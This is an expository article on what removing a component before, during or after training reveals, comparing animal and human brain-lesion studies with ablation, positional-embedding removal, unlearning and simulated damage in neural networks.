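# Removing Parts of a Neural Network During Training and After Training: What Each Reveals

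## Two times to remove a part, and the question each one answers

Brains and artificial neural networks both learn by changing the strength of connections between their parts. A common way to study such a system is to remove a part and see what goes wrong. Neurologists study people with brain injuries, physiologists make lesions in animals, and machine learning researchers set part of a model to zero. A component is any part of a network that can be removed this way, such as a single weight, a neuron, a larger block, or a direction in the network's internal activity.

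A researcher can remove a component after the system has finished learning and measure the damage, which tests whether the finished system uses the component to perform. Or the researcher can remove it before or during learning and see what the system still learns, which tests whether the system needs the component to learn. Experiments on rats show that neither answer implies the other. An animal may rely on part of its brain to perform a task it could have learned without that part, or may need the part only while learning.

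Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, trained rats to press a lever twice with a gap of 700 milliseconds. Over weeks, each rat developed its own elaborate and very repeatable routine for filling the gap. Before training some of the rats, the experimenters used a virus to silence neurons running from the motor cortex to the dorsolateral striatum, a movement area deep in the brain. Although the virus reached only about half of these neurons in the treated areas, none of these rats mastered the task, including those that kept training past 60,000 trials. Every control rat mastered it within 30,000 trials, after 18,620 on average. When the experimenters silenced the same pathway in rats that already had the skill, performance did not suffer. This suggests that the rats needed the pathway to learn the routine but could perform it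 without the pathway afterward.

Maren, Aharonov and Fanselow (1997) found the reverse in an older experiment, *Neurotoxic lesions of the dorsal hippocampus and Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats*. They gave rats mild shocks in a chamber and later measured how much the rats froze when they returned to it. Rats learned to fear the chamber normally if their dorsal hippocampus had been destroyed a week before training. The same lesion made 1 or 28 days after training removed most of that fear, while a lesion at 100 days did less harm. Maren and colleagues suggest that an intact rat learns the chamber as a combination of sights, smells and textures, which requires the hippocampus, while a rat without one relies on single cues.

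This second result is less clear-cut than the first. The rats had also learned to fear a tone, and the lesions weakened that fear whether they were made before or after training. Electrolytic lesions, which destroy passing nerve fibres as well as local neurons, modestly impaired fear of the chamber even when made before training. A later review, *The Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex in the Conditioning and Extinction*, cites work in which lesions made before training impaired learning when rats got only one trial. So the fallback route may need more practice than the normal one.

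### How an artificial network learns

An artificial neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step the network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong the outputs are. The training program then works out, for every weight, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. These slopes together make up the gradient, and the program moves every weight a little way downhill. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the update is

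θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights, z for a training example, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This procedure is gradient descent. Nothing in the rule assigns jobs to components. A weight moves when moving it would reduce the current error, given what all the other weights are doing at that moment, and this is the reason timing matters so much for removal.

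Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Both stages use the same update rule.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. For every token in its input, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it in two ways. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies over a mixture weighted by relevance. After them comes a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, whose neurons transform the information at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling,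 the arithmetic for one layer is

stream after = stream before + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each attention head or MLP only adds a term to a running sum, so a researcher can delete one term and leave the rest of the calculation in place. Ablation means switching a component off by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to a value taken from another input. Post hoc ablation is ablation of a trained network with no further training. Later components then receive an altered sum, so their outputs change too, and sometimes these changes make up for part of the ablated component's lost contribution within the same forward pass (self-repair).

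### Two units and one target

A network with two weights is enough to show that the questions differ. Each of its two units multiplies the input, 1, by its own weight, and the network adds the results, so the output is w₁ + w₂. The target is 1 and the loss is the squared error, (1 − w₁ − w₂)².

The slope of this loss is the same for both weights, −2(1 − w₁ − w₂), so gradient descent moves both by the same amount at every step. Start from w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0. The output is 0.6 too low, the two units share the shortfall equally, and training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. (With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to 0.52 and 0.12, and every step removes 40% of whatever shortfall remains.)

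Removing unit 1 from the trained network drops the output to 0.3 and gives a squared error of 0.49. If unit 1 had been missing from the start of training, unit 2 would have grown from 0 to 1 and made up the whole shortfall, leaving no error at the end. So unit 1 matters a great deal to the trained network's performance, even though a network can learn the task without it. Maren and colleagues found the same pattern in the hippocampus.

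If training resumes after the late removal, unit 2 grows from 0.3 to 1, and the network ends up exactly as it would have after the early removal. Compensation is when other parts take over the work of a removed part, and in this toy case it is complete.

Any two weights that add up to 1 solve the task. Gradient descent ended at 0.7 and 0.3 only because of the starting weights, and swapping them would have given unit 2 the weight of 0.7. So the error of 0.49 is specific to this trained network, and another training run on the same task could give a different error for the same unit.

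The toy network cannot reproduce the result from the motor cortex, because either unit can always learn the task alone. In artificial networks, positional embeddings, which give a transformer explicit information about word order, are an example of a component that helps with learning and can then be removed. The common version rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position before attention heads compare them. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared three models, each trained for 16,000 steps. One had the embeddings throughout, one never had them, and the third had them for 14,000 steps and trained without them for the final 2,000. The third model matched the one that kept its embeddings and beat the one that never had any.

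A transformer without positional embeddings can in principle work out word order for itself, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Gelberg and colleagues show that it learns to do so slowly. At the start of training, all the token vectors are nearly alike, attention spreads almost evenly over them, and the gradients that would train a head to prefer one position over another are tiny. The embeddings supply that preference from the first step. Once the heads have formed, the embeddings hurt performance on texts longer than any in training, because those texts produce unfamiliar rotation angles. This was the practical reason for dropping them. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a 120-billion-parameter model, adopts the same recipe and restates the finding that dropping the embeddings at the very end of pretraining does no harm, while dropping them earlier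 leaves a worse model.

The embeddings were "needed to learn" only to a degree, since the model without them still learned, but less well on the same training budget. The trained model needed the last 2,000 steps to adjust after its embeddings were removed, whereas the rats in Wolff and colleagues' study kept their skill without retraining.

Late removal can also mislead about performance, the one thing it is supposed to test. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) points out that a structure may form early in training, lose its use, and remain, like the human tailbone, after other parts of the network have adapted to it. Suppose one head adds 5 to a number in the residual stream and a later neuron subtracts 5. Ablating only the head shifts the output by 5, although removing both would change nothing. A drop in performance therefore shows that the rest of the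 network is not adapted to the component's sudden absence, but not whether the component was doing useful work.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar limit for induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and predict the same continuation. Ablating one in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that point in training, but not that the formation of these heads caused the ability to develop. Testing that requires intervening while the heads are forming.

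### Four cases

The experiments on removal fall into four cases, which differ in what goes and in whether learning continues afterwards.

| Case | What the experimenter does | Result in the two-unit network | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early removal | Takes the part out before or during learning, and lets learning continue | Unit 2 grows to 1, no error | Can the system learn the ability without the part? |
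| Late removal | Takes the part out after learning and tests at once | Output 0.3, squared error 0.49 | Does the finished system depend on the part? |
| Late removal with further training | Takes the part out after learning, then trains again | Unit 2 grows from 0.3 to 1, no error | Can the remaining parts take over, and how fast? |
| Signal removal | Leaves every part in place but withholds the examples or updates that would teach the ability | Weights stay at 0.4 and 0, output 0.4 | Does the ability develop without this signal? |

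Early removal and signal removal are both kinds of training-time removal, and people often confuse them. Early removal trains the network on all the data but without one of its parts, while signal removal keeps every part but withholds some of the training signal. Data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data, is signal removal. Gradient routing controls which weights each example can update, so it withholds the signal from only some parts of the network.

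Real experiments do not always fit one row. Dropout switches off random units at every training step and restores them afterwards, so no unit is missing for long. Brain lesions are harder to classify because researchers cannot stop an animal from learning after surgery. Maren and colleagues, for example, gave their rats a week to recover before testing them. Injury to an adult brain is therefore nearly always late removal followed by at least a little further training, and an early lesion leaves years of learning still to come. A researcher can freeze an artificial network's weights so that no training follows a late removal.

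### Relearning cost

After the late removal, the two-unit network has a squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.36 before training. It performs worse than it did untrained, even though unit 2 still has the 0.3 it learned.

Further training shows this. With the learning rate still at 0.1, unit 2 takes 9 steps from 0.3 to bring the squared error below 0.01, and would take 11 from 0. The relearning cost is the amount of further training needed to bring a removed ability back to its former level, and here the leftover learning reduces it by two steps. This cost has to be compared with the training needed by a network that has the same parts but never learned the task. The signal-removal network, which has both units, needs only 4 steps once it gets the missing example, but it needed 4 steps in the first place, so it saves no steps.

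Low performance straight after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone. The knowledge may be intact but cut off from the output, or enough of it may survive elsewhere to make recovery quick. This matters most for unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or skills. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. A model can meet that standard when questioned but diverge from the retrained model under further training. Unlearned models tended to recover the forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data that did not contain it, which ideally would not happen in a model that had never seen that content.

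Researchers measure how quickly a model relearns in different units. Earlier studies cited in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) timed relearning in seconds, which depends on the hardware. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) counts the epochs, or full passes through the data, until the loss on the removed examples falls to a fixed threshold. Using the original model's loss as the threshold did not distinguish the unlearning methods, because most of them let the model return to that loss within one epoch.

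Wolff and colleagues made a comparable measurement in rats. They injected the striatum of trained animals with a drug that reverses learned changes at synapses, and performance fell to the level of early training. The rats then took about 24,700 trials to return to their former level, while control rats took 18,620 to learn the task for the first time. The two figures use different criteria, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the earlier training sped up relearning.

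Difficulty relearning a skill after a removal can also have more than one explanation. When Wolff and colleagues silenced neurons running from the thalamus to the striatum in trained rats, the rats lost the skill and did not regain it with extended retraining. The memory could have been gone, or it could equally have survived in connections the rats could no longer use, with the rats also having lost a pathway they needed to relearn the skill.

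## Brain injury early and late in life

A brain injury in infancy is an early removal followed by years of learning, and for decades many researchers expected the learning to make up for most of the damage. The idea came from the American neurologist Margaret Kennard, who removed the same parts of the motor cortex from monkeys of different ages in the 1930s. Adults became partly paralysed, but she reported "little immediate effect on motor performance" in infants. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber later named the Kennard principle, which holds that brain damage does less harm the earlier in life it happens.

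Kennard never stated such a principle, as Fitch, Alexander and Threlkeld (2013) point out in *Early neural disruption and auditory processing outcomes in rodent models*, and her results were more mixed than it suggests. Her infant monkeys developed moderate deficits as they grew up, and early lesions did more harm in regions already close to maturity. Lesions on both sides of the brain left permanent deficits at every age, and adult monkeys recovered to some extent if more than four weeks passed between operations. Later studies of the motor and visual cortex found no significant benefit from early injury, according to Kolb's *Patricia Goldman-Rakic* (2024), a review of the research that did most to overturn the principle.

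### Deficits that appear with age

Patricia Goldman-Rakic, who published as Patricia Goldman in the 1970s, studied the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. She compared two of its regions in rhesus monkeys, the dorsolateral cortex on the upper outer surface and the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes.

Her tests relied on short-term memory. In the delayed-response task, a monkey sees where a reward is, waits a few seconds while a screen hides the possible locations, and then chooses one. The correct location changes from trial to trial, so the monkey must remember the latest one. In delayed alternation, the monkey must pick the side it did not pick last time. Monkeys that lose the dorsolateral cortex after infancy fail both tasks.

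*Developmental Determinants of Cortical Plasticity* (Goldman, 1972) describes operations on infants about two months old and on juveniles of 18 to 24 months. Both groups had roughly ten months to recover before testing began, at 12 months of age for the infants and 28 to 34 months for the juveniles. Infants that had lost the dorsolateral cortex did much better on both tasks than juveniles with the same lesion, but infants that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex did as badly as the juveniles. At this point the Kennard principle seemed to hold for the dorsolateral cortex but not for the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex.

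Later tests gave different results for both regions. Kolb describes four monkeys with early dorsolateral lesions that matched controls on delayed response at 12 months. Two of them had large impairments at 24 months, and all four were severely impaired at 28 months. Monkeys that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex in infancy declined at a younger age. They performed as well as controls at 2.5 months but had deficits on the same tasks by one year. In Goldman's experiment, though, some of these deficits did not last. Only one of the four monkeys with early orbitofrontal lesions learned delayed alternation at a normal speed at 15 months, but all four could do the task at 24 months.

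| Age at testing | Dorsolateral cortex removed in infancy | Orbitofrontal cortex removed in infancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 months | – | Same as controls |
| 12 months | Same as controls | Impaired |
| 24 months | Two of four badly impaired | All four solve delayed alternation |
| 28 months | All four severely impaired | – |

The table combines different groups of monkeys and different tasks, and the groups were small. Goldman's retest also allowed 500 or 1,000 trials, down from 2,000 in the first round. On delayed alternation, two of her four dorsolateral monkeys still met the standard at 24 months. The other two failed, including one that had passed earlier, and all four made more errors than any control.

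Goldman had added the retest as a routine check at the end of the experiment and had not expected it to show much. From the first round alone, she would have concluded that a monkey can do without the dorsolateral cortex if the loss comes early enough, but cannot do without the orbitofrontal cortex. The retest suggested the opposite. The result of an early removal can therefore depend as much on when the researcher tests the system as on when the part was removed.

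### Before birth and just after it

Goldman-Rakic also operated on monkeys before birth. Goldman and Galkin (1978), in *Prenatal removal of frontal association cortex in the fetal rhesus monkey*, removed the tissue that would have become dorsolateral cortex from four fetuses and returned them to the womb. They operated between days 102 and 119 of a pregnancy that lasts about 165 days. One monkey, which lost this tissue on both sides at day 106, performed like unoperated monkeys throughout its development and showed no sign of the late deficits that followed operations in infancy.

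The brains of these monkeys had also developed differently. After the earlier operations, extra folds appeared in undamaged cortex, some at the back of the brain, far from the lesion. The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, contains neurons that normally send their fibres to the dorsolateral cortex. These neurons die if a monkey loses that cortex after birth. They survived in almost normal numbers when the operation took place by day 106, and in reduced numbers when it was at day 119. Goldman and Galkin suggest that the fibres may have found other targets. The anatomical findings come from several animals, but the evidence for normal behaviour after damage to both sides comes from a single monkey.

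Even this early in life, an earlier injury can lead to a worse outcome. Bryan Kolb, the author of the review, spent more than 40 years studying early brain injury in rats. His rats did worst if they lost the medial frontal cortex in the first few days after birth. As adults, they were more impaired than rats that had the same operation in adulthood. Rats operated on at about 7 to 10 days old did unusually well, and the neurons in their remaining cortex grew more branches and connections.

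This is probably because the cortex is at a different stage of development at these two ages. In rats, new neurons migrate to their places until about three days after birth. By the second week they have arrived and are forming many connections, so the brain can build new circuits around a gap. A newborn rat's brain is at roughly the stage of a human fetus halfway through pregnancy, while a newborn monkey's is far more mature, so Kolb compares infant rats with fetal monkeys rather than newborn ones.

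Fitch and colleagues found a similar effect of timing on hearing in rats, where the safer age depended on the type of damage. Small lesions on both sides of the cortex impaired the ability to tell rapid sounds apart more when made while neurons were still migrating than when made afterward. But when they cut the supply of blood and oxygen to one side of the brain, the order reversed. Injury at a stage comparable to premature birth caused deficits that disappeared by adulthood, while injury at a stage comparable to full-term birth caused permanent ones.

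### Rewiring, takeover and regions not yet in use

An animal can perform normally after an early lesion for at least three reasons. Its brain may have grown or kept connections it would normally lack (rewiring). Another region may have taken on the work through its existing connections (takeover). Or the animal may have been tested before the missing region would normally have started doing that work, leaving nothing to compensate for.

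Anatomical studies provide good evidence of rewiring in cats and rats with early frontal lesions and in monkeys that Goldman-Rakic operated on before birth, but Kolb reports no sign of it in Goldman-Rakic's first studies, on monkeys operated on in infancy. Yoshikawa, Nakamachi and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Neonatal versus Adult Unilateral Decortication in a Mouse Model*, removed much of the left cortex from mice, either at 7 days old or in adulthood. The mice then walked along a ladder while a camera recorded slips of the right forepaw. The mice with early lesions slipped less at 4, 8 and 12 weeks after surgery. They also had more neurons running from the undamaged right cortex to the right side of the spinal cord. Most such same-side connections normally disappear during development, so the young mice may simply have kept some that adults had already lost.

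A second lesion can test whether a neighbouring region has taken over the function of a damaged one. If it has, removing it should cause a deficit that the same removal would not cause in a normal animal. Kennard and McCulloch report this result in monkeys in *Motor Response to Stimulation of Cerebral Cortex*. Removing the cortex just in front of the motor areas, or just behind them, did not weaken normal monkeys, but it made movement markedly worse in monkeys that had lost the motor areas in infancy.

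Even if the neighbouring areas had always been able to control movement as a backup, that would not fully explain this result, because adult monkeys that lose the motor areas become severely weak while the neighbouring areas are still intact. Something about those areas must differ when the loss comes early.

Goldman had similar evidence about the orbitofrontal cortex. Monkeys that had lost only this region recovered the ability to perform delayed alternation by 24 months, but monkeys that had also lost the dorsolateral cortex did not. She concluded that the dorsolateral cortex had taken over the function once it had matured.

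The late deficits after dorsolateral lesions need a different explanation. Kling and Tucker had found that infant monkeys lost their normal delayed-response performance if surgeons removed the caudate nucleus, an early-maturing part of the striatum, along with the dorsolateral cortex. Goldman proposed that the caudate does the task in every young monkey, and that the dorsolateral cortex only becomes important later. In unpublished experiments, she and a colleague had made small lesions in the caudate alone. At one year old, these monkeys failed tests that monkeys without dorsolateral cortex could pass. If the caudate did the task only when the cortex was missing, these monkeys should have passed, because their cortex was intact.

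Other observations fit her account. Unoperated monkeys were worse at delayed alternation at 15 months than older ones were, as expected if a region the task relies on was still immature. Harry Harlow's group had found that dorsolateral lesions caused substantial delayed-response deficits only when made at 18 or 24 months. Goldman-Rakic also used cooling to temporarily disable prefrontal areas in developing monkeys, and the results were similar to those from the lesions.

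Goldman concluded from this that an undamaged region can take over from a damaged one if the two are related and the undamaged region is still immature, or "uncommitted", at the time of injury. The dorsolateral cortex could take over from the orbitofrontal cortex because it matures late, but the orbitofrontal cortex matures early and could not take over from the dorsolateral cortex.

Some sparing after early damage does last. Researchers removed area TE, a region involved in recognising objects, from newborn monkeys and found only mild visual deficits at 4 to 5 years old, although the same lesion does more harm in adults. In the same study, early damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, impaired recognition memory as severely as late damage. The TE result is better evidence of real compensation than a normal score at 12 months, because monkeys would normally depend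 on area TE by the age of 4 to 5.

### Removing input instead of tissue

Researchers can also leave the brain intact and remove the experience it would have learned from, which is the biological version of signal removal. In the best-known case, from the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for the first two or three months of its life and then opened it. Almost no neurons in the visual cortex responded to that eye any more, and the kitten behaved as if blind when it had to rely on it. The eye still worked, and neurons in the thalamus still responded to it. Closing one eye of an adult cat for as long had no such effect.

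Closing a kitten's eye can have lasting effects on its vision if it happens between about the fourth week after birth and about the end of the third month. When kittens are most vulnerable, a few days of closure are enough. A critical period is a stretch of development like this one, in which an intervention has lasting effects that it would not have later. Artificial networks can also have critical periods.

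Most of the damage came from competition between the two eyes. When only one eye is open, its connections strengthen and take over the parts of the cortex that the other eye would have used. If lack of use alone explained the damage, closing both eyes should have cut the cortex off from both, but Hubel and Wiesel found that many neurons still responded to light afterward, although often abnormally. Opening the closed eye after the critical period brings back little of its vision, even if the experimenter then covers the good eye.

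The two-unit network in the previous section lost nothing by getting its missing example late. The kittens, however, kept learning without the missing signal, and that learning used up the capacity the signal would have needed. Whether a system can catch up after losing a signal therefore depends partly on what else it learns in the meantime.

Experience can also change when a critical period ends. In the studies that Fitch and colleagues review, rats that spent their first month in constant white noise developed a disordered map of pitch in the auditory cortex. The noise also seemed to prolong the critical period by keeping the cortex immature, while hearing pulsed tones seemed to end it sooner. An animal's age is thus only a rough guide to how far its brain has developed.

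### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

The effect of losing part of the brain late in life also depends on whether the loss is temporary or permanent. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied rats that had learned the lever-pressing task described in the previous section. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily switches neurons off, into the motor cortex of five rats, and the rats' performance collapsed. Yet rats with permanent lesions of a much larger part of the motor cortex had no trouble with the task when they returned to it 5 to 10 days after surgery.

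One rat lost the skill after the smallest dose of muscimol but performed normally ten days after a permanent lesion. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely to see what would happen.

The rats had no chance to practise between the lesion and the test, so they did not recover by relearning the task with other parts of the brain, which is the usual explanation for such recoveries. Each rat also returned to the particular movements it had used before, which would be unlikely if it had learned the task afresh.

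Otchy and colleagues also studied zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. In these birds, an area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Silencing Nif with muscimol turned the birds' songs into something like the babbling of young finches. But when the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the songs were close to normal by the time the birds started singing again two days later.

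The experimenters then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, activity in HVC fell sharply and recovered over the following hours. Their songs were often badly distorted at first but were reliably back to normal by the second day. The most likely explanation is that neurons in HVC became easier to excite, which made up for the missing input. In a computer model of HVC, removing the input slowed the signal and often stopped it partway through the song. Letting each neuron adjust its own sensitivity restored the signal. The birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early before they recovered, which supports the model, although other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

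So Nif did not store the song or compute how to produce it, but HVC had come to rely on its input. Otchy and colleagues call this a permissive role, as opposed to an instructive one, in which an area supplies information that the behaviour needs. Temporary silencing cannot distinguish the two roles, and neither can post hoc ablation, which in this respect is more like muscimol than a stroke.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that an animal may recover because the damaged area was never directly involved, or because another area has compensated for its loss. Eye movements in monkeys are an example of compensation. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each have their own connection to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter* explains that destroying either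 area alone causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. A researcher who made single lesions and tested the monkeys a few weeks later might wrongly conclude that neither area mattered.

### Injury in children

The most impressive evidence of recovery in humans concerns language. Nearly all adults rely mainly on the left hemisphere to understand and produce sentences, and a large stroke there often causes lasting language problems. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) studied 15 people, aged 9 to 26 when tested, who had such a stroke around the time of birth. Twelve of their healthy siblings served as controls.

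Participants lay in a brain scanner and judged whether sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" were correct. The siblings all relied mainly on the left hemisphere. Fourteen of the 15 stroke participants relied mainly on the right, in areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. The other one had one of the two smallest strokes in the group. On language tests outside the scanner, including tests of complicated grammar, the stroke participants did as well as their siblings. The only significant difference was on a very easy test, where the stroke participants scored 98% and their siblings 99.7%.

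The right hemisphere normally handles some language tasks, such as recognising emotion in a voice. The stroke participants recognised emotion as well as their siblings did. They also used the right hemisphere to do it, in areas that overlapped surprisingly little with those they used for sentences.

Newport and colleagues think this is possible because young children use both hemispheres for sentences more than adults do. The right hemisphere would then be expanding a job it already had, before the left had specialised in it. This resembles Goldman's rule about related, immature regions, and she had suggested a similar explanation for language in 1972. It also explains why language either stayed on the left or moved to the matching areas on the right, and did not settle in unrelated parts of the brain.

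Even this recovery was incomplete, since most of the participants had mild problems with executive function, such as slower processing and a slightly smaller short-term memory. Newport and colleagues had also selected them carefully, including only people born at full term who had had a particular kind of stroke and had no treatment-resistant epilepsy or other condition affecting the brain. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, a critique of the idea that brain regions readily take on new functions, however, most people who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities in movement, thinking or behaviour.

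Outcomes are often worse when early damage is spread through both hemispheres. *Early Diagnosis and Early Intervention in Cerebral Palsy* (Hadders-Algra, 2014) reviews injuries to the white matter (the brain's long-distance wiring) between about 24 and 34 weeks of pregnancy. When these injuries leave cysts, more than 80% of the children develop cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement and posture, compared with half to three quarters of infants with damage to only one side. The injury also kills many of the temporary neurons that guide growing fibres into the cortex, and it often affects the thalamus and cerebellum. No healthy matching region remains in the other hemisphere to take over, and the injury has disrupted the process that would build new connections.

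Children can also show a deficit only some time after the injury, as Goldman-Rakic's monkeys did. Hadders-Algra offers two explanations. The damaged region may become important only at the age when more complex abilities normally develop. Or the injury may be getting worse, because inflammation can continue for months or years. The second explanation is less likely for the monkeys, whose lesions were surgical, but in children the two are hard to separate.

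Rewiring does not always help either. Early in development, each hemisphere connects to both sides of the spinal cord, and most of the same-side connections disappear by about the age of two. After an early injury to one hemisphere, the other may keep its same-side connections and use them to control the weaker hand. Children with more of these connections tend to be worse at using their hands together, partly because moving one hand also moves the other. The extra connections may still be better than none. Yoshikawa's young mice had more of them and walked better than mice injured as adults, whose brains had fewer ways to compensate. That comparison does not show whether the young mice walked as well as healthy ones.

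The most extreme cases are hemispherectomies, in which surgeons remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy. Elimari and Lafargue (2020), in *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind*, describe a man who lost his left hemisphere at the age of 5 and had above-average language and intelligence at 26. Yoshikawa and colleagues summarise clinical reports which suggest that age at surgery also affects movement. Young children often kept or improved their control of the limbs on the affected side, while patients operated on between middle childhood and adulthood became paralysed on that side.

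Case series like these cannot isolate the effect of age. A child who needs a hemispherectomy usually has a hemisphere that already works badly, so the healthy one may have taken over its functions long before the operation. Improved movement after surgery is hard to explain otherwise. The causes of injury also change with age: premature babies tend to have white matter damage, full-term babies have strokes in large arteries, and older patients have tumours, accidents and other kinds of stroke. By the time of testing, someone injured at birth has usually had far longer to recover than someone injured at 40. Nobody can measure an infant's language before a stroke, which is why Newport's group used siblings for comparison. Doctors are also more likely to write up a remarkable recovery than an ordinary one.

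Larger studies of childhood stroke do not show a simple advantage for the young. *Structural networking of the developing brain* cites research in which children who had a stroke at an earlier age had weaker cognitive abilities overall, although the relationship was not linear and depended on other factors. Together with the animal experiments, this supports a more modest claim than the Kennard principle. Young brains can compensate in ways that adult brains mostly cannot, by keeping connections they would otherwise lose or by shifting functions to regions that have not yet specialised. Whether this leads to a better outcome depends on which region is missing, the brain's stage of development and how much healthy tissue remains.

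Adults can also compensate for large losses if the damage comes slowly. Low-grade gliomas are brain tumours that grow over years, and Elimari and Lafargue report that 93% of patients had no functional impairment within a year of surgery to remove them. More than 70% of people who have had a sudden stroke still have some impairment up to 11 years later. The comparison is not entirely fair, because surgeons choose which tissue to remove, often while testing the patient's abilities during the operation. But a slow tumour gives the rest of the brain years to adjust while the affected region is still partly working. Some apparent effects of age may therefore come from how suddenly the damage happened.

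## Simulated damage at different points in learning

A researcher can train many copies of a network from the same starting weights and damage each copy in the same way at a different point in training. This isolates the effect of age at injury, which studies of patients cannot do.

### Regular and irregular verbs

Much of this work uses the English past tense. Most verbs follow a rule (talk, talked), but some are exceptions (go, went). People also apply the rule to invented verbs (wug, wugged). A small network receives the sounds of a verb and learns to output the sounds of its past tense. Psychologists disagreed about whether people have separate mechanisms for the rule and the exceptions, and both sides used evidence from damage.

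In 1993 the psychologist Virginia Marchman severed random connections in such networks, either before or during training. Networks that learned only regular verbs did worse for a while but had no lasting deficits. When the vocabulary also contained exceptions, the networks learned the exceptions quickly and mostly kept them, while their learning of regular verbs became increasingly vulnerable to injury. The networks had only one mechanism, although it looked as if the damage had hit a separate mechanism for rules and spared a memory for exceptions. Their answers for invented verbs also did not fit the loss of a rule.

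Marchman attributed the lasting deficits to entrenchment. By the time of a late injury, the surviving connections already have values that suit the verbs learned so far, so changing them to recover one verb disturbs others. A critical period can therefore result from what a network has learned, without any ageing process that makes it less able to learn.

Thomas and Johnson extended this work in *The computational modelling of sensitive periods*. They removed 75% of each network's connections at one of eight points in training, then gave every network 500 more epochs to recover. If training had always stopped at epoch 500, a network injured at epoch 490 would have had only 10. Performance on regular verbs recovered about equally well whenever the damage occurred, but performance on exceptions recovered less after later damage.

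The damage impaired different verbs in the two studies. Thomas and Johnson attribute this to regular verbs being numerous and alike, so that they benefit most from the connections that remain. From epoch 100 onwards, weak connections in their networks also had a small chance of being permanently deleted, so some of the decline with age came from the design.

A failure to recover does not prove that a system has become less able to learn. The remaining part may be too small for the task. To rule this out, a researcher has to show that an equally small system can learn the task from scratch.

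### Residual Normality

Neuropsychologists often infer how the mind is organised from what patients can no longer do. Some adults with brain damage can read familiar words but not invented ones, which suggests they have lost a route that turns letters into sounds but kept one that recognises whole words. Some children with dyslexia show the same pattern, and many researchers explained it similarly, proposing that one route had failed to develop.

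That explanation assumes that the other route developed as usual. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, call this assumption Residual Normality, the idea that when one part of a system fails to develop, the rest develops normally and independently. They thought it unlikely in most cases. For example, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, had scored in the normal range on face recognition tests, and some researchers concluded that this ability had developed normally. Closer testing suggested that people with the syndrome relied on single features, while other people also used the arrangement of the whole face.

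Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's first simulation compared the same kinds of damage before and after learning. Their network had 50 units between its input and output and learned 500 artificial verbs, 410 of them regular. Undamaged networks got every verb right and applied the rule correctly to 77% of invented ones.

| Damage | Present from the start of training | Applied after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
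| Connections removed | Losing 80% leaves regular verbs at about 90% correct | Losing 2.5% has the same effect |
| Random noise added to the middle units | No learning at a noise level of 0.2 | Some ability remains at 0.7 |
| Units made to respond more sharply to their input | Little effect | Vowel-change exceptions fall from 100% to 30% |

Removing connections from a trained network also removes the knowledge stored in them, whereas an untrained network loses only capacity and can learn the task with the connections that remain. Noise does more harm when it is present from the start, because the network never gets a clear version of what it should learn. A network that has already been trained can tolerate a good deal of noise.

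Even when early and late damage caused similar deficits, performance differed across types of verbs. When an early-damaged and a late-damaged network did equally well on regular verbs, the early-damaged one was worse at exceptions and better at applying the regular rule to invented verbs. Regular verbs had taken up most of its limited capacity during training, leaving little for the exceptions.

The comparison is seriously limited because the networks damaged late got no further training. The gap between 80% and 2.5% therefore reflects the benefit of training after the damage as well as the timing. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accepted that freezing the weights after late damage was unrealistic. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2005), in *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, studied late damage followed by relearning by retraining a damaged network that read single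 words.

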